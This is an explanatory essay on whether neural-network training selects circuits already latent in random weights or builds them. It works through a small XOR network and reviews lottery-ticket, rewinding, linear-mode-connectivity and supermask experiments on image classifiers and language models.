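# Does Training Discover Circuits Latent at Initialization or Build Them New?

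## What it can mean for a circuit to exist before training

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. At first the weights are random and the outputs are useless. Training changes the weights in small steps until the outputs are mostly right. When researchers examine the trained network, they often find organised parts inside it, such as a group of units that detects curves or one that copies a word from earlier in a text. There are two broad accounts of where these parts come from. One is that a large random network already contains something like them, and training picks them out. The other is that training builds them piece by piece from weights that had no particular organisation.

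The alignment researcher John Wentworth described the first account as "a selection process rather than a construction process" in a comment on the overview essay *Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. His example of pure selection is Solomonoff induction, an idealised prediction method that starts with every possible program and discounts those that don't fit the data. He contrasts this with biological evolution, which took a very long time to build anything that acts like an agent.

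The answer affects when to look for the circuits behind unwanted behaviours such as deception. If training selects these circuits from the random initialization, someone could in principle look for them before training begins. If training builds them instead, the search would have to happen during the training run, when they form.

### A network small enough to write down

The "exclusive or" task, XOR for short, takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1 and asks for 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Textbooks like it because it is about the smallest task that needs a real network. As *Dissecting a Small Artificial Neural Network* (2025) explains, one neuron between input and output is too few, so the simplest network in that study has two. Here is one of that size, with neurons A and B:

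$$A = \mathrm{ReLU}(1.1x_1 - 1.0x_2 + 1.2)$$
$$B = \mathrm{ReLU}(-0.9x_1 + 1.2x_2 + 1.0)$$
$$\text{output} = 0.9A + 0.8B$$

Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant (its bias), and applies the ReLU function, which replaces any negative result with zero. Neurons side by side form a layer, and a deep network stacks many layers, each feeding the next. The textbook chapter *The Construction of Deep Neural Networks* counts biases among the weights, which gives this network eight weights, compared with billions in large networks.

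The eight numbers stand in for a random initialization, the weights a network has before training. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), which trains an XOR network of the same shape, draws every starting weight from a bell curve. According to *The Construction of Deep Neural Networks*, starting from zero would be a disaster, partly because identical neurons receive identical corrections and never become different. A number called the seed determines the random draw. The same seed or another one may determine the order of the training data.

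| Inputs | Wanted | A | B | Output at the start | Output with both biases set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.88 | 0.00 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 2.3 | 0.1 | 2.15 | 0.99 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 1.94 | 0.96 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.21 | 0.33 |

Counting any output over 0.5 as a "yes", the untrained network answers yes to everything and gets half the cases right.

Gradient descent improves it by reducing a measure of error, here the average squared difference between output and target, which starts at 2.66. The gradient is the list of slopes showing how fast the error would change with each weight, and each step moves every weight a little against its slope. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) writes the rule as $p \leftarrow p - \eta \nabla f(p)$, where $p$ stands for the weights, $f$ for the error and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the step size.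 The slope for A's bias is 2.78, so at a learning rate of 0.05 that bias drops from 1.2 to 1.06. After all eight weights have moved, the error is 0.96. Large training sets do not fit in memory, so in practice stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient at each step from a random batch of examples.

Pruning a network means setting some of its weights to zero, usually the smallest ones after training. A mask $m$ is a list with a one for each weight kept and a zero for each weight removed. The remaining subnetwork is $f(x; m \odot \theta)$, where $\theta$ is the full list of weights and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. After pruning, a researcher can rewind the remaining weights, which means resetting them to their values at initialization or early in training.

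The last column of the table shows the effect of the mask that removes the two biases. The remaining six weights keep their random values, and the network now gets all four cases right.

It also has a circuit. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines a circuit as a computational subgraph made up of a set of features and the weighted connections between them. A feature is something that a neuron or a combination of neurons responds to. With the biases gone, A responds to "first input but not second", B responds to "second but not first", and the output adds the two. Any mask yields a subnetwork, but a subnetwork is a circuit in this sense only if it carries out a computation that somebody can identify.

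### Four senses of "already there"

Whether the XOR circuit was in the network before training depends on which of four claims we mean. They are ordered from the claim that gives the random initialization the largest role to the one that gives it the smallest.

The strongest claim is that the function is *active at the start*, meaning that the untrained network already computes it and the result can be read from a neuron or a simple weighted sum of neurons. An example would be a neuron in an untrained image network that happens to respond to vertical edges. Researchers can test such a claim by giving the network inputs and measuring how its neurons respond. Olah and colleagues describe useful tests, including collecting the images that make a neuron fire most, generating artificial ones, and rotating them to see whether the response fades as it should. If no neuron passes, and no weighted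 sum fitted to some inputs works on new ones, the claim is false.

XOR fails this test in the tiny network. Both neurons stay above zero on all four inputs, so the ReLU never changes their values and each neuron is a linear function of the inputs. Any weighted sum of the two is also linear, so its outputs at (0, 0) and (1, 1) must add up to the same total as its outputs at (1, 0) and (0, 1). In the table both totals are 4.09, whereas for XOR they are 0 and 2.

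Wentworth argues in *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* and the discussion below it that edge detectors may well be active at initialization but that a dog detector almost certainly is not, because there are too many possible functions. With $n$ yes-or-no inputs there are $2^{2^n}$ possible yes-or-no functions: 16 for two inputs, over four billion for five, and more than $10^{300}$ for ten. No network has enough neurons to compute more than a tiny fraction of the functions of even ten inputs. Dog detection is more special than a function picked at random, but Wentworth doubts that it is special enough for the argument not to apply.

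A function is *obtainable by pruning* if a random network computes it once some weights are removed and the rest keep their random values. XOR in the tiny network is an example. Researchers call such a subnetwork a strong ticket and the mask that selects it a supermask. *A Unified Framework for Quantized and Continuous Strong Lottery Tickets* (Kumar and Natale, 2026) states the strong lottery ticket hypothesis as the claim that large enough random networks contain sparse subnetworks that match a small trained network without any training. One good mask, checked on fresh data, confirms a particular case. Refuting a case is harder because a failed search proves little unless it covers every mask. Such a search is possible for the tiny network, which has only 256 masks, and *Double-Scoring* (2026) does the equivalent for a network with one hidden layer of eight neurons to benchmark its own search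 method. Nobody can do this for a network of useful size, so refuting a case there would require a proof.

Whether this counts as "already there" is disputed. Wentworth objects that masking changes what the neurons compute. Before masking, neuron A fired on all four inputs. Afterwards it fired strongly on just one, and nothing in its earlier behaviour looked like "first but not second". His extreme example is a network with many parallel connections between each pair of neurons, of strengths 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, where keeping the right ones gives any desired total strength. Masking can turn that network into any circuit with the same number of neurons, yet it seems wrong to say that the original network held anything useful.

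A commenter replied that the counting argument, at least, does not carry over to pruning, since the number of subnetworks also grows enormously with network size, and that "contains" can fairly mean "contains under pruning". Both points seem right. They support the claim that the subnetwork exists, but they don't answer the complaint that much of the solution came from choosing the mask.

How much pruning itself contributes to a circuit depends on what it may remove. Deleting whole neurons from a single hidden layer leaves the remaining ones computing exactly what they did before, so a circuit found this way is close to one that was already active at the start. Deleting individual weights changes what the neurons compute. *Structured vs. Unstructured Pruning* (2026) studies how much weaker whole-neuron removal is and describes the gap as exponential in its title. In the tiny network, deleting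 either neuron leaves a plain sum, which cannot compute XOR.

*Within linear reach* is a claim about small changes to all the weights at once. Move the weights from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_0 + \Delta\theta$ and the output is roughly

$$f(x;\theta_0) + \Delta\theta \cdot \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0),$$

an expression that is linear in the change $\Delta\theta$. Raise A's first weight and its output weight by 0.1 each, and the network's output for (1, 0) goes up by 0.33, where the formula gives 0.32. Raise both by 1 and the output goes up by 4.20, where the formula gives 3.20. The approximation holds only while the weights stay close to home. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (2019) shows that as networks become very wide, they can stay that close throughout training. Wentworth builds his revised picture on this result: what the start provides is the set of functions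 the linear formula can produce, and training chooses among those. For example, a very wide network might have no neuron that responds to dogs, while thousands of minute weight changes, none of which alters what any neuron does, add up to a dog score.

The test is to fit the linear formula directly to the data and compare the result with an ordinarily trained network. For squared error, fitting the formula means solving one large system of equations. The claim fails if the linear fit is clearly worse, or if ordinary training moves the weights out of the region where the formula holds. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) states that this regime, called lazy training, is a by-product of particular choices about how to scale the network, and that linearized networks are much less powerful than fully trained ones.

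XOR is not within linear reach of the tiny network, because every function the formula can produce there is again a plain sum with the same two equal totals. The first step of gradient descent leaves that region, because afterwards A is clipped to zero on (0, 1) and B is clipped to zero on (1, 0). The four senses therefore do not nest neatly, since pruning this network can produce XOR but no linear change can.

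The weakest claim is that a function is *favoured by the start*, meaning that it is not yet present but the initial weights make it more likely to form than the alternatives. The tiny network could also solve XOR by counting, with one neuron computing $x_1 + x_2$, the other computing $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, and an output that subtracts twice the second from the first. But neuron A starts with one positive and one negative weight, and neuron B starts with the opposite signs, which makes the circuit that compares the inputs more likely. The first training step keeps all four signs and shrinks both biases, but only a full run would show which circuit forms.

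Testing whether the initial weights favour a circuit takes many training runs. Researchers can vary the data order while holding the initial weights fixed, then vary the weights while holding the data order fixed. If the circuit changes with the weights but not the data order, the initial weights favoured it. Correctly predicting how the circuit will change when a few initial weights are altered would be stronger evidence. If the circuit varies as much with data order as with the weights, the initial weights did not determine which circuit formed. If the same circuit forms from all initial weights, the task favoured it, not the particular random draw.

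*Feature Purification* (2020) proves a result about a process in which useful features grow out of a random start early in training. By the end of that phase, the pattern of neuron firing has little correlation with the initial one, and the paper calls the process "fundamentally different" from the linear analysis.

"Built", then, has four meanings as well, one opposite each sense.

| If the function was not... | ...then "built" means |
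|---|---|
| active at the start | something had to change before the network computed it at all |
| obtainable by pruning | no selection of the initial weights was enough, and some had to take new values |
| within linear reach | the weights had to move far enough for the linear formula to break down |
| favoured by the start | the random draw gave no hint that this circuit would form instead of another |

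A circuit can be built in one of these meanings and not in another, as XOR is in the tiny network.

### Existing, being found, and explaining success

The best-known idea in this area is the lottery ticket hypothesis. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, proposed that a random network contains a subnetwork that does as well as the whole network when trained alone from its original initial weights. Suppose the full network reaches its lowest error on held-out data at step $j$, with test accuracy $a$. Under the hypothesis, some mask keeps only a small fraction of the weights and gives a subnetwork that reaches its own lowest held-out error at step $j' \leq j$, with test accuracy $a' \geq a$. They call this subnetwork a winning ticket. It still has to be trained, so its existence does not show that any function was present before training.

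That is a claim about existence. Frankle and Carbin separately proposed, as an "untested conjecture", that gradient descent on the whole network finds and trains that same subnetwork. They also asked whether having a winning ticket is necessary or sufficient for training to succeed, which is a question about what explains that success. In *The Puzzling Success of Overparameterization*, Martinelli, Brea and Gerstner (2026) collected more than 30 quotations from papers, lecture notes and websites that rely on the lottery picture. Some of the quotations present the conjecture as an established result. Martinelli, Brea and Gerstner suggest that "trainable subnetworks hypothesis" would have been a safer name.

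A subnetwork could exist without training ever finding it, because gradient descent does not evaluate subnetworks individually. *Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* points out that a neuron's output mixes contributions from a vast number of overlapping subnetworks, so a good one may have no visible effect on any neuron. Wentworth adds that if no neuron in a potential dog circuit correlates with dogs while the rest of the network is attached, nothing would lead gradient descent to strengthen the circuit. A commenter on his essay disagreed, arguing that each connection belongs to many subnetworks, good and bad, and that its gradient in effect measures how much it helps the good ones against the bad. If so, even a faint signal might be enough for training to strengthen a good subnetwork. There may also be no single winning ticket to find, since Grosse and Backes (2020), in *How many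 winning tickets are there in one DNN?*, conclude that a network has a distribution of capable subnetworks. Settling the question requires tracking the weights of a known ticket as the full network trains and checking whether the trained network relies on them for its task.

Using tickets to explain why training succeeds requires still more evidence. The popular argument is that bigger networks train better because they hold more tickets. Martinelli and colleagues observe that this assumes one good ticket is enough whatever surrounds it, and that tickets succeed or fail more or less independently. Neither assumption is obviously true, because subnetworks share neurons and the leftover weights keep contributing to the output until training suppresses them. In the tiny network, the good subnetwork outputs 0.33 for the input (1, 1), but putting back just two weights raises the output to 2.21.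 Martinelli and colleagues offer a rival explanation that doesn't involve tickets, in which extra weights give gradient descent more directions in which to escape from poor solutions. To choose between the two explanations, a researcher has to put a ticket into a larger network, or spoil the one it has, and see whether training still succeeds.

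## The original lottery ticket experiment and its results on larger networks

Before Frankle and Carbin's experiment, engineers had been pruning networks for decades and could often remove over 90% of a trained network's weights without hurting its accuracy. This raised the question of why anyone trained the large network first. The usual answer was that the sparse network left after pruning trained badly on its own. With new random weights, it learned more slowly and ended up less accurate. Frankle and Carbin instead reset each surviving weight to its original value at initialization.

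### Iterative magnitude pruning

Their method goes as follows.

1. Draw random initial weights $\theta_0$ and keep a copy.
2. Train the network to the end.
3. Find the 20% of the remaining weights that are closest to zero and switch them off in the mask $m$.
4. Reset the surviving weights to their values in $\theta_0$, which gives the subnetwork $m \odot \theta_0$.
5. Train that subnetwork and go back to step 3, stopping when the network is small enough.

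After $n$ rounds, a fraction $0.8^n$ of the weights remains, so about half are left after three rounds, 21% after seven and 3.5% after fifteen. A very sparse ticket therefore requires fifteen or more full training runs. A one-shot version takes less compute because it trains the network once and removes all the unwanted weights together. It also finds tickets, but not ones as small.

A ticket combines weights from before training with a mask, the list of weights to keep, which is made after training. This means nobody could have identified the ticket in the untrained network. Much of the later argument is about how much of a ticket's success is due to the weights and how much to the mask.

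### Results on small networks

The smallest test used LeNet on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. LeNet has 266,000 weights, and each neuron receives all the outputs of the previous layer. The other tests used three convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. These were trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. "Speed" in the table is the number of training steps before the error on held-out data reaches its lowest point. Both gains are relative to the full network.

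| Network | Weights | Largest gain in speed (weights kept) | Largest gain in test accuracy (weights kept) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 266,000 | 1.6 times (21%) | 0.3 points (13.5%) |
| Conv-2, CIFAR-10 | 4.3 million | 3.5 times (8.8%) | 3.4 points (4.6%) |
| Conv-4, CIFAR-10 | 2.4 million | 3.5 times (9.2%) | 3.5 points (11.1%) |
| Conv-6, CIFAR-10 | 1.7 million | 2.5 times (15.1%) | 3.3 points (26.4%) |

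Moderate pruning improved the accuracy of both LeNet and the convolutional networks. LeNet didn't fall back to the full network's accuracy until only 3.6% of its weights, about 9,600, were left. The convolutional networks stayed above their original accuracy until about 2% of their weights remained.

The control experiment kept each ticket's mask but drew fresh random weights, three times per ticket, to test whether the mask alone explained the ticket's performance. In LeNet, the original weights made a large difference. With 21% of the weights left, the original ticket learned 2.5 times as fast as the version with fresh weights and was half a percentage point more accurate. Accuracy with fresh weights began to fall below the full network's at that size, while the original tickets' accuracy didn't fall below it until 2.9% of the weights were left. The mask alone still helped in Conv-2 and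 Conv-4, where accuracy with fresh weights held steady or even improved under moderate pruning.

Frankle and Carbin found that a ticket's weights move further during training than the other weights do. The ticket's advantage therefore isn't that its initial weights happen to lie close to their trained values, so that they need little training.

These results support the lottery ticket hypothesis for the networks in the table, since they include subnetworks of the kind it describes. They don't test the separate conjecture that SGD finds and trains such a subnetwork, because iterative magnitude pruning shows only how a subnetwork behaves on its own. Experiments that put tickets back into larger networks give more direct evidence about that conjecture.

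Frankle and Carbin also had trouble in the original paper with two deeper networks for CIFAR-10: VGG-19, with 20 million weights, and a 20-layer residual network, in which shortcuts carry signals past some of the layers. (The paper calls the residual network ResNet-18, but some of the same researchers later pointed out that it is ResNet-20.) At the usual learning rate of 0.1, pruning found no winning tickets in either network, and the pruned networks did no better with their original initial weights than with new random ones. Lowering the rate to 0.01 restored the advantage of the original weights but made the full residual network less accurate. Warmup, which raises the learning rate gradually from zero, worked better. With warmup, VGG-19 had winning tickets containing as few as 1.5% of its weights. The residual network had them with as few as 11.8%, though only at a peak rate of 0.03. Frankle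 and Carbin could not explain why warmup was necessary.

### Failures at scale

In *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018) asked, as an engineering question, whether the weights that survive pruning are worth keeping. For seven pruning methods, they compared two ways of training the pruned network. The first was the standard practice of fine-tuning, a short extra round of training that starts from the trained weights. The second was to keep only the pruned network's shape, draw new random weights and train from scratch, either for as many passes through the data as the large network had or for roughly as much computation.

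For methods that remove whole filters or layers, training the pruned network from scratch did as well as fine-tuning it, or better. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in a thousand classes, one pruned ResNet-34 reached 72.56% accuracy with fine-tuning and 73.03% from scratch with the longer training. For methods that remove individual weights, as Frankle and Carbin's did, training from scratch mostly matched fine-tuning on CIFAR, but on ImageNet a ResNet-50 with 60% of those weights removed reached 76.09% with fine-tuning and only 74.91% from scratch.

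Neither comparison uses the original initial weights, so Liu and colleagues also ran the lottery ticket test itself. They used CIFAR-10 and two learning rates. These are their figures for a ResNet-50 after one-shot removal of 80% of the weights:

| Initial learning rate | Original initial weights | Fresh random weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90.92% | 89.71% |
| 0.1 | 91.83% | 91.69% |

The ticket clearly outperformed fresh weights only at the low learning rate, and its result there was worse than that of fresh weights trained at the standard rate. When Liu and colleagues removed whole filters, the original weights gave no advantage at either rate.

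Replying to Liu and colleagues in the final version of their paper, Frankle and Carbin confirmed that VGG-19 trains well from fresh random weights with up to 80% of its weights removed. They suggested that large networks have so many excess weights that they remain easy to train after moderate pruning. Beyond 80%, the original initial weights mattered, and with those they could remove up to 98.5% of the network. Later measurements fit this explanation. In the similar VGG-16, even random pruning does no harm as long as more than 16.8% of the weights remain, so removing 80% is too little to show whether the original initialization is better than an ordinary one. But the reply depends on learning-rate warmup, so it doesn't answer Liu and colleagues' complaint about the standard learning rate.

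In *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*, Gale, Elsen and Hooker (2019) tried the experiment on two bigger problems, ImageNet with ResNet-50 and English-to-German translation with a Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. They removed between 50% and 98% of the weights, then retrained each pruned network both from its original initial weights and from new random ones. At each level of sparsity, they trained five copies of each of five masks for the Transformer, and three copies of each of three masks for ResNet-50.

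None of these networks matched the ones pruned gradually during training. For the runs from fresh weights, the gap grew with sparsity, and doubling the training time did not close it. Gale and colleagues could not replicate the lottery ticket effect and thought the scale of the tasks was the likely reason. Their experiment was not an exact repetition, because their masks came from a single run of gradual pruning rather than from repeated rounds of training and resetting. The difference turned out not to matter much, because Frankle and Carbin, who proposed the hypothesis, soon ran into the same failure.

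### Rewinding to an early step

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) got around this problem in *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* by slightly changing step 4. They rewound the surviving weights to $\theta_k$, the values the full network had reached after $k$ steps of training, instead of resetting them to $\theta_0$. The revised hypothesis is that for some $k$ much smaller than the total number of steps $T$, there is a sparse mask $m$ such that $m \odot \theta_k$ trains to the full network's accuracy in at most $T-k$ further steps.

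Rewinding to a point very early in training was enough. For VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, rewinding to step 100 out of 112,000 gave subnetworks that beat the full network with no warmup. ResNet-50 on ImageNet needed more training, but Frankle and colleagues could remove 70% of its weights without losing accuracy by rewinding to a point 4.4% of the way through.

This change made the method work on larger networks, but it weakened the claim about initialization, because a subnetwork taken at step $k$ has already been trained for a while as part of the full network. Frankle and his coauthors decided that "winning ticket" no longer fit, since the name implies a lucky draw of initial weights, and they call these subnetworks "matching" instead.

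### Stability and linear mode connectivity

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) traced the effect of those hundred steps to the randomness of SGD. Two runs that start from identical weights still see the training images in a different order, with different random crops and flips. They sometimes reach similar solutions anyway, but not always.

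To find out which, Frankle and colleagues make two copies of the network at step $k$ and train both to the end with different randomness, which gives weights $W_1$ and $W_2$. Then they blend the two and measure the error $E$ of each blend:

$$E_\alpha = E\big(\alpha W_1 + (1-\alpha) W_2\big), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

The instability of the network is the highest error along this line minus the average error of its two ends. If it is close to zero (they allow two percentage points), the two trained networks are *linearly mode connected* and the network at step $k$ is stable. "Linearly" here refers only to the straight line between the two trained networks, not to whether a network behaves as a linear model of its weights, which is the sense used in "within linear reach".

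Two networks that both solve XOR can still fail this test. One network computes $A = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $B = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$ and outputs $A + B$. The other is the same with the neurons swapped. Averaging the two networks' weights turns every input weight into the average of 1 and −1, which is zero, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every input and gets half the cases wrong. The barrier is therefore 50 percentage points high, even though the two networks contain the same circuit.

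In the real networks, stability at initialization was associated with the tickets' success. The table gives results for tickets reset to initialization and trained with standard settings, at the highest sparsity where at least one rewinding point worked.

| Network | Full network | Ticket, original weights | Same mask, fresh weights | When subnetworks become stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 98.3% | 98.2% | 97.5% | at initialization |
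| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 91.7% | 88.5% | 88.8% | 0.8% into training |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 93.7% | 90.9% | 91.0% | 1.6% into training |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.1% | 73.7% | 73.4% | 5.5% into training |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 78.1% | 75.7% | 75.5% | 3.5% into training |

In every network but LeNet, two copies of the ticket trained from initialization ended up with a high error barrier between them, and the original weights gave almost no advantage. When Frankle and colleagues rewound the weights to a point in training where the subnetwork was stable, it also matched the full network's accuracy. This explained why Frankle and Carbin had needed low learning rates and warmup, which make the subnetworks stable from initialization.

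The full networks also become stable, but later. An unpruned ResNet-50 becomes stable at epoch 18, about 20% of the way through training (an epoch is one pass through the data), whereas its best subnetworks do so at epoch 5. Those subnetworks were selected with a mask from the end of training, which may be why they are more stable.

### Relearning an old solution

Stability and success are correlated, but the correlation doesn't explain either one. In *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win*, Evci, Ioannou and colleagues (2020) proposed that a ticket succeeds because training returns it to the solution its mask came from. The mask lists the weights that one particular trained network relied on, so it is little better than an arbitrary mask unless retraining leads to that network again.

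They tested this on a small convolutional network for MNIST with 95% of its weights removed and on a ResNet-50 for ImageNet with 80% removed and the rest rewound to an early training step. They compared the tickets with networks that had the same mask but random starting weights. On MNIST, the tickets started closer to the pruned solution, at a distance of 13.6 compared with 17.5 for the random networks. On ImageNet, the tickets were at a distance of 39 from the pruned solution after training, and the random networks were at 216. An error barrier separated the pruned solution from the random networks but not from the tickets.

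Networks with similar weights can behave differently, so Evci and colleagues also counted how often the networks gave different answers. The ResNet-50 tickets disagreed with the pruned solution on 9.4% of test images, compared with 20.3% for random starts with the same mask and 16.2% for other pruned networks made from different initial weights. Combining the votes of five tickets raised accuracy by only 0.54 points, compared with 2.89 for five random starts, so the five tickets were close to being the same network.

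There is still a gap in this argument. A very steady training process might bring each round close to the last as a side effect, without the return being the reason for success. Maene, Li and Moens (2021), in *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning*, closed much of that gap with an intervention. They added a penalty to the training error for resembling any earlier solution:

$$J(\theta) = \frac{\lambda}{|\Theta|} \sum_{\theta_r \in \Theta} \cos^2\!\big(\theta \odot m,\; \theta_r \odot m\big),$$

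where $\Theta$ is the set of solutions from previous rounds and the cosine measures how nearly two lists of weights point in the same direction. With the penalty on, the subnetworks could still train, but they had to train to something new. Their advantage vanished. They did about as well as the same masks with fresh random weights, and the penalty made no noticeable difference to networks that started from fresh weights. Maene and colleagues also tried penalising resemblance to the most recent solution alone. The network then went back to the one before it, and the method could still find tickets.

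If tickets work because training returns to the old solution, steadier training should produce them without rewinding. Maene and colleagues tested this by training ResNet-20 with larger batches, which make SGD less noisy. With the usual batch size of 128, tickets reset to initialization did no better than fresh weights, and each round of pruning ended at a solution almost unrelated to the last. Results were mixed at around 512. At 1,024 and 2,048, successive solutions were very close together, and the original initial weights again had a clear advantage over fresh ones.

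Maene and colleagues present this as showing that large networks, too, can be rewound all the way to initialization. It does show this for ResNet-20, but that network has only 274,000 weights, about as many as LeNet. They didn't run the full experiment on ResNet-50 and ImageNet, which by their estimate would have taken over 350 days on their two graphics cards. Instead they lowered the learning rate from 0.4 to 0.1. The ticket's shortfall shrank from 2.4 points to 2.0, while the full network's own accuracy dropped from 76.1% to 72.1%. The smaller shortfall fits their claim, but the result is still far from a winning ticket. They hypothesise that every network has tickets and that failing to find them only means the training was too unstable, which may be true but would be very hard to refute.

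In *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Paul, Chen and colleagues (2022) investigated what information the mask provides to a network that has been returned to an early training step. Each possible setting of the weights can be treated as a point in space. A trained network is surrounded by a region of equally good networks, all reachable from it in a straight line without a rise in error. A mask confines training to a flat slice of the space. In ResNets trained on CIFAR and ImageNet, Paul and colleagues found that pruning succeeds when the new slice still intersects the good region around the previous solution, and appears to fail when it doesn't. The mask therefore specifies the slice in which to look for good solutions, and SGD can find them there if it is robust enough to return to the same region from a slightly different starting point.

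This also explains why the method needs so many rounds. Each cut pushes the network away from its solution. If the region is narrow, a large cut overshoots it, while a cut of 20% followed by retraining can stay within it and produces new small weights to remove in the next round. But these small shifts add up over many rounds. On ImageNet, Paul and colleagues found error barriers between the earliest and the last successful solutions, even though each was connected to the next. Maene and colleagues also found barriers between successive rounds at very low and very high sparsity. Evci and colleagues' account, in which a ticket falls back into the same basin, therefore seems right for one step of pruning but too simple for the whole process.

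This work complicates the idea that the ticket was already present at initialization. Specifying which 9,600 of LeNet's 266,000 weights to keep takes up to about 60,000 bits, and the choice came from training the full network. Paul and colleagues note that choosing the mask at random, or by the size of the weights at the rewinding point, gives worse results, so the early weights alone don't seem to be enough to identify the ticket.

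### How much depends on the random draw

If the initial weights determined one ticket, repeating the procedure from the same weights should produce it again. When Grosse and Backes tried this without controlling the randomness of training, each run produced a different ticket, and the tickets overlapped no more than expected by chance. Overlap rose above chance when they reduced the randomness. By the test for "favoured by the start", this counts against the initial weights determining the subnetwork, because data order changes the result so much. It doesn't show that the weights are irrelevant, since many different slices may pass through one good region.

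The converse experiment keeps the mask and changes the weights. Frankle and Carbin ran this as a control, and the ticket lost its advantage. This is weaker evidence for lucky initial weights than it seems, because which neuron takes on which role is arbitrary, as the swapped XOR networks show. A mask that keeps the inputs of neuron A is useless to a network in which neuron B ends up with A's role, even if that network would build the same circuit.

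Adnan, Jain and colleagues followed up this possibility in 2025, in *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*. They trained two full networks from different random weights, matched the neurons in one to those in the other, and rearranged the first network's mask to fit the second. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the second set of initial weights trained to markedly higher accuracy with the rearranged mask than with the original. Much of what seemed to be a lucky draw may therefore have been a matter of how neurons are labelled, with the random weights influencing which neuron takes on which role and the overall pattern of connections carrying over from one draw to another. However, the matching needs a trained copy of the second network, so this method also uses information from training.

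Some results give the initial weights a larger role. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) found that a ticket doesn't need its exact starting values as long as each weight keeps its original sign. They also found masks that give a network well above chance accuracy with no weight training. Evci and colleagues argue that the sign result fits their own account, because a ticket tolerates any change small enough that training still leads it to the old solution.

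Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, examined how winning tickets represent features, which accuracy figures cannot show. They used an artificial task made of logical clauses, simple enough for them to read off the combination of channels the network uses to represent each feature, which they call the feature's code. In winning tickets, the features were already near their final codes at initialization, in places where they interfered little with one another. Measures of a feature's distance and movement often identified tickets better than the usual weight-based methods. This is the most direct evidence in this line of work that a random initialization can favour a particular mechanism, but it comes from a toy task, and the features had not yet reached their final codes at initialization. The result is also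 compatible with Frankle and Carbin's finding that ticket weights move further than others, because a small change in a feature's code may require a large change in the weights.

In realistic networks, nobody has managed to identify a ticket at initialization that matches what pruning after training finds. Several methods exist for pruning an untrained network, but Frankle reports in his 2023 doctoral thesis that the only useful information they extract is what proportion of weights to remove from each layer. Shuffling which weights they remove within a layer doesn't affect accuracy, whereas shuffling a real ticket's mask in the same way lowers it. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, a 2025 position paper, accepts that tickets exist broadly but gives the difficulty of finding them in advance as one reason they have had little direct practical use. It quotes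 Frankle as saying that people should no longer work on lottery tickets as a research area.

### Language models

Almost all of this evidence comes from image classifiers. The experiment failed on Gale and colleagues' Transformer, which started from random weights, but Brix, Bahar and Ney reported success on that architecture in 2020 with the rewinding version. That same year, a group led by Tianlong Chen found tickets in BERT, an early language model, without rewinding. However, they started from BERT's pretrained weights, which had already been through a full pretraining run.

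*The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) takes the same approach with current models. It studies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a pretrained language model earns a reward when an automatic check confirms its answer. A random subset of the weights is enough for this training if it isn't too small, so there is no need to search for a special one. In vision networks that start from random weights, however, random subnetworks do clearly worse than tickets when pruning is severe. The abundance of tickets in a pretrained model suggests that the model learned most of what it needs during pretraining, but it isn't evidence about what the initial random weights contained. Running the original experiment on a large language model would require pretraining it at least fifteen times, which may be why recent work starts with pretrained models.

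### Which senses survive

For small networks, the experiments support the weakest of the four senses. LeNet's initial weights bias training towards a particular region of solutions, since runs with different data orders end up there, and a ticket with its original weights beats the same mask with fresh ones. Winning tickets don't support the stronger senses, because they still have to be trained. Nobody in these studies fitted the linear formula to a ticket, and the distance a ticket's weights move is, if anything, a reason to doubt that the formula could have reached the solution. Except in Bebchuk and Shavit's toy example, the researchers measured accuracy, distances and disagreements but did not identify circuits, and two networks that agree on most images could still work differently.

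At ImageNet scale, circuits are not latent at initialization under ordinary training, even in the weakest sense. ResNet-50's ticket reaches 73.7% accuracy with its original weights and 73.4% with fresh ones, so the original draw adds about 0.3 percentage points. By the fifth epoch the weights do favour a particular region, so something in those first epochs, and not the random draw alone, determined where training would go. In the large-batch experiments, the same initial weights of a ResNet-20 strongly favour one solution when SGD has little noise and hardly favour it when SGD is noisy. How much the initial weights determine the outcome therefore depends on the training process as well as on the weights.

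## Supermasks: useful subnetworks in networks that were never trained

A winning ticket still has to be trained, but in 2019 Zhou and colleagues found subnetworks that classify images with their random initial weights unchanged. They came across these subnetworks while studying a narrower question about the lottery ticket procedure, which was whether pruning needs to set the unwanted weights to zero or whether freezing them at their initial values would work just as well.

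Except under very heavy pruning, tickets did clearly better with the unwanted weights set to zero than with them left at their initial values. Zhou and colleagues guessed that training had already been moving most of those weights towards zero, and that setting them to zero completed the move. To test this, they froze an unwanted weight at zero only if it had moved towards zero during training, and otherwise left it at its initial value. These networks matched ordinary tickets under light pruning and beat them under heavy pruning. Zeroing the same number of unwanted weights at random did worse, and zeroing the ones that had moved away from zero did worse still.

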